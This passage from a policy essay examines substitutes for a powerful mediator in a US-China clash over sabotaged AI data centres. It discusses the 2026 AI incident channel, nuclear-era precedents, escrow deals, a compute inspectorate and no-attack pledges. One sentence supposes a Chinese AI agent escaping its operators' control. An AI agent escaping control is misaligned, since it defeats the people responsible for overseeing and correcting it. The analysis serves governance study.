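Delaney gives two more reasons to expect a negotiated ending. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to talk before a major war. And if it were worried enough about superintelligence to attack American data centres, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. Mazarr thinks AI progress will be gradual and uneven, so neither country will face a single moment after which it has lost. If so, the weaker side would lose little by accepting each ceasefire,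 as in the upper rows of the table. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

The US and Chinese governments could probably settle a clash over one damaged data centre by themselves, especially if nobody had died and they had not yet accused each other publicly. The bigger danger is that the clash would be part of a dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In *Will China and the United States Pursue Strategic Stability?*, Swaine (2026) sees a rising possibility of a severe crisis or conflict there, "but not more broadly", and still considers a near-term war very unlikely. Delaney notes that attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. The two sides would then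 have to agree on Taiwan as well as compute, and the secret concessions and ambiguous apologies that ended their earlier crises would be much less likely to satisfy either of them.

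## What could take the place of a powerful mediator?

No outside state could coerce both the United States and China, so several substitutes would together have to do what Washington did in South Asia. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up one of these substitutes, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

### The AI incident channel

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later Xi ended a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced that they had agreed.

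The American text comes from the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it. The Chinese text is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
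| Dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

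"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the two texts cover the same subject. Neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, points out that the two sides also haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Neither text sets a deadline for replying, which is a serious omission because Chinese leaders have often left American calls unanswered.

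Bessent wanted each government to warn the other quickly if something went seriously wrong with one of its own models. Such warnings would help if a Chinese AI agent escaped its operators' control and Beijing wanted to explain, but they would help less if an American data centre failed and Washington wanted to ask whether China was responsible.

The United States and the Soviet Union made a more useful agreement in 1971, on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each had to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons. Each also had to report signs of interference with its missile warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war. Either could ask the other for information. An AI version could also require each side to report signs of interference with a data centre.

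The choice of officials also matters, because trade and finance officials can discuss how to test models but may not know what their own country's military hackers are doing. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Bessent has led the American side. The two militaries agreed separately in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found the Chinese statement light on details, and neither government has said how the military and AI channels would work together.

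The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed, more specifically, that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. The Chinese account mentions neither this agreement nor the incident channel, and Udinmwen (2026),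 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The sentences from September therefore remain the clearest written commitment.

The talks have not slowed the competition over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

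Once the channel works, it will carry messages, but it cannot make them believable. In the earlier example, one unexplained failure raised the American estimate that China was still sabotaging data centres from 20 to 56 per cent. A Chinese denial would leave the estimate at 56 per cent, because China would deny it whether guilty or innocent. Suppose Washington instead asked for network records that an innocent China could produce 80 per cent of the time and a guilty China only 20 per cent. Receiving them would cut the estimate to about 24 per cent. The two governments would have to agree in advance which records to exchange, since neither would want to open its networks during a crisis.

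The United States and China have tried something similar. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that each country would respond promptly when the other asked for information about malicious cyber activity, and they planned a hotline for problems with those requests. They also promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the promise. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, was accusing China of breaking that promise.

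### Pakistan between Washington and Tehran

In 2026 Pakistan, whose crises the United States had often mediated, became a mediator between the United States and Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by choking off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. During March Pakistan carried proposals between Washington and Tehran.

On 7 April, hours before Trump was due to begin the much heavier strikes he had threatened, Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, publicly asked him to wait two weeks. He asked Iran to open the strait for the same period. Trump agreed that evening and said that Sharif and the army chief, Asim Munir, had requested the delay. Iran accepted the ceasefire too.

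The two sides immediately disagreed about the terms. Sharif had announced that the ceasefire covered Lebanon, but Israel and the United States said it did not. Vance led an American delegation to talks in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April, which ended without an agreement, and the United States began to blockade Iranian ports the next day. On 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire, again citing a request from Sharif and Munir. In late September ABC News still described traffic through the strait as significantly reduced since the start of the war.

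Pakistan could not punish either side, but it carried messages and gave Trump a way to postpone an attack without appearing to give in to Iran. It was much less successful at vouching for commitments. Sharif's word on Lebanon did not bind Israel or the United States, and Pakistan could not prevent the blockade.

This is encouraging evidence for weaker mediators, but it applies only partly to a clash between the United States and China. Iran was far weaker than the United States, and Trump told the news agency AFP that he believed China had persuaded Iran to negotiate. If he was right, Pakistan had the help of a great power, and in a US–China clash no other great power would be available to play that role.

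Algeria vouched for a deal in 1981, when Iran was holding 52 Americans hostage and the United States had frozen Iranian assets. The two governments would not sign an agreement with each other, so each gave its commitments to Algeria. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England. The money could leave the account only after Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, so neither government had to act first and trust the other to follow.

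A similar arrangement could handle compensation for a damaged data centre, or the return of seized chips. It would not work for a pause in AI training, because a government can restart a training run at any time, whereas Iran could not take the hostages back once they had flown out.

Whoever holds the money also has to resist pressure from both sides. When the United States and Iran exchanged prisoners in September 2023, $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue went to accounts in Qatar, to be used only for humanitarian purchases. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, American officials said that Qatar had agreed not to let Iran use the money for the time being. Qatar hosts a major American air base and had little reason to refuse. A custodian between the United States and China would need to be independent of both countries or equally dependent on them.

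### The UN and an inspectorate for data centres

The UN secretary-general can carry messages and give leaders an excuse to stop, as U Thant did in 1962. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the secretary-general can also bring a threat to peace before the Security Council without a government's request. But the Council could do little more than talk, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Each can also veto candidates for secretary-general, so the secretary-general usually has access to both governments but no power over them.

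An inspectorate could offer independent information, which the secretary-general cannot. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The new authority would inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power.

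Yonadav Shavit described one way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the records accounted for the snapshots. Inspectors would only need to examine a random sample of chips. If a country used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for forbidden training, a sample of 300 would include at least one of the 1,000 about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). The method fails if the country keeps chips inspectors do not know about, so Shavit would also track chips from the factory onwards.

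The IAEA is in one respect a discouraging model for an AI inspectorate, which would need far more access in the United States and China than the IAEA has ever had. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, but the United States and China accept them only at civilian sites that they choose to offer. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

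Governments may also expel inspectors when they are most needed. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors left the country within two weeks.

Records of training runs would be of little help in identifying who had damaged a data centre, so the two governments would need forensic investigators. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, Britain invited inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In April they confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say who had used it, and Russia continued to deny responsibility. Investigators from an AI body might similarly establish that malicious code had caused a failure, but not who wrote it. They could still calm a crisis if they found that the cause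 was a faulty cooling system.

### Promising in advance not to attack

On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have kept it through every crisis since their nuclear tests. It forbids "undertaking, encouraging or participating in", directly or indirectly, any action aimed at damaging these installations. It covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and places that store significant quantities of radioactive material.

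India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations, with the latitude and longitude of each, every 1 January since 1992. They did so again on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after firing missiles at each other's air bases.

India and Pakistan's pledge not to attack each other's nuclear sites held in May 2025, but fear of retaliation or radioactive fallout might have protected the sites anyway. The pledge has no inspectors, and the lists of sites the two countries exchange are secret. India could also strike Nur Khan air base, close to Pakistan's nuclear planning headquarters, without breaking the pledge.

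The closest equivalent is Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Listing the protected sites would be fairly easy, because large data centres are visible from space. The hard cases would be military data centres and those in third countries.

By promising not to sabotage AI projects, the United States and China would give up more than India and Pakistan did in their 1988 pledge. Neither India nor Pakistan needed to destroy the other's reactors to feel safe. A government that expected to lose the AI race might regard sabotage as its last means of stopping its rival, and MAIM depends on the threat of sabotage. Covert breaches would also be hard to detect.

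A narrower pledge against missile strikes, bombing and other physical attacks would be easier to keep. Each side could see whether the other had complied, and both would avoid the kind of attack most likely to lead to war. The pledge would not cover cyber sabotage, so it could limit escalation but might not prevent a clash.

Such a pledge would have to be in place before a crisis. In December 1985, Rajiv Gandhi and Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, agreed on the idea behind the 1988 pledge, but the two countries did not exchange lists until six years later.

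### Could trading partners impose costs together?

No single country that supplies the chip industry could risk punishing the United States, but a larger group might share the danger. In the earlier bargaining example, A stops fighting only if it expects to lose more than 0.1 by continuing. Suppose ten trading partners could each impose a penalty of 0.02. If all ten were certain to act, A would face a penalty of 0.2 and stop. If A doubted them, it would stop only if it thought each partner more than 50 per cent likely to act. If three partners dropped out, that threshold would rise to about 71 per cent.

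The group would fail to restrain A if A feared falling behind. In the example where B kept training during a ceasefire, fighting at once was worth 0.40 to A and waiting was worth at most 0.19. Only a penalty above 0.21 would make A wait, and all ten partners together could not impose one that large.

The sanctions on Russia show how long a determined government can hold out. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and restricted much of its trade, but the war was still going on three years later. China and the United States both have much larger economies than Russia, and sanctioning either would cost its trading partners more.

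The partners also would not treat the two powers alike. Many depend on American military protection or on Chinese trade, and some depend on both. The United States already has considerable influence over them. For instance, its new rules on overseas data centres affect what companies in third countries can rent to Chinese customers.

Washington and Beijing can punish each other more effectively than outsiders could. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and ABC News reports that the United States was still working in September 2026 to restore shipments to appropriate levels. But a penalty from a rival can look like another attack and so invite retaliation. Clinton's threat to blame Pakistan in 1999 did not have this problem, because the United States was not fighting in that conflict.

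### The nearest combination

| Function | Nearest substitute for Washington | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Technical records exchanged by prior agreement; outside investigators | Agreement on which records to share; access for investigators |
| Carrying messages | The incident channel, with a weaker state as a backup | Defined triggers, named operators and a deadline for replies |
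| Vouching | A third country that holds money or goods until both sides have acted | Anyone who could vouch for a halt in training |
| Penalties | Economic retaliation by the rivals; joint action by trading partners | A neutral power strong enough to punish either side |
| Face-saving cover | The UN secretary-general or a state such as Pakistan | A reason for leaders to use it if they do not already want to stop |

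The most promising combination is a working incident channel, a pledge against physical attacks on data centres, and a mediator both governments have chosen in advance. The channel would let Washington ask about a failure and Beijing answer with evidence. The pledge would rule out the most dangerous reprisals while they talked, and the mediator could publicly ask both sides to wait. Together, these could end a clash over one damaged data centre if both governments wanted to stop.

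A mediator such as Algeria, Pakistan or the UN would lack the leverage that Washington had in South Asia, because neither Trump nor Xi would lose much by breaking a promise to it. None of the substitutes removes the commitment problem either.

The incident channel is the easiest part to improve. The two governments could name the officials who will answer it, set a deadline of a few hours for a first reply, and list suspected interference with a data centre among the reasons to use it. None of this would require either side to slow its AI development or admit inspectors.
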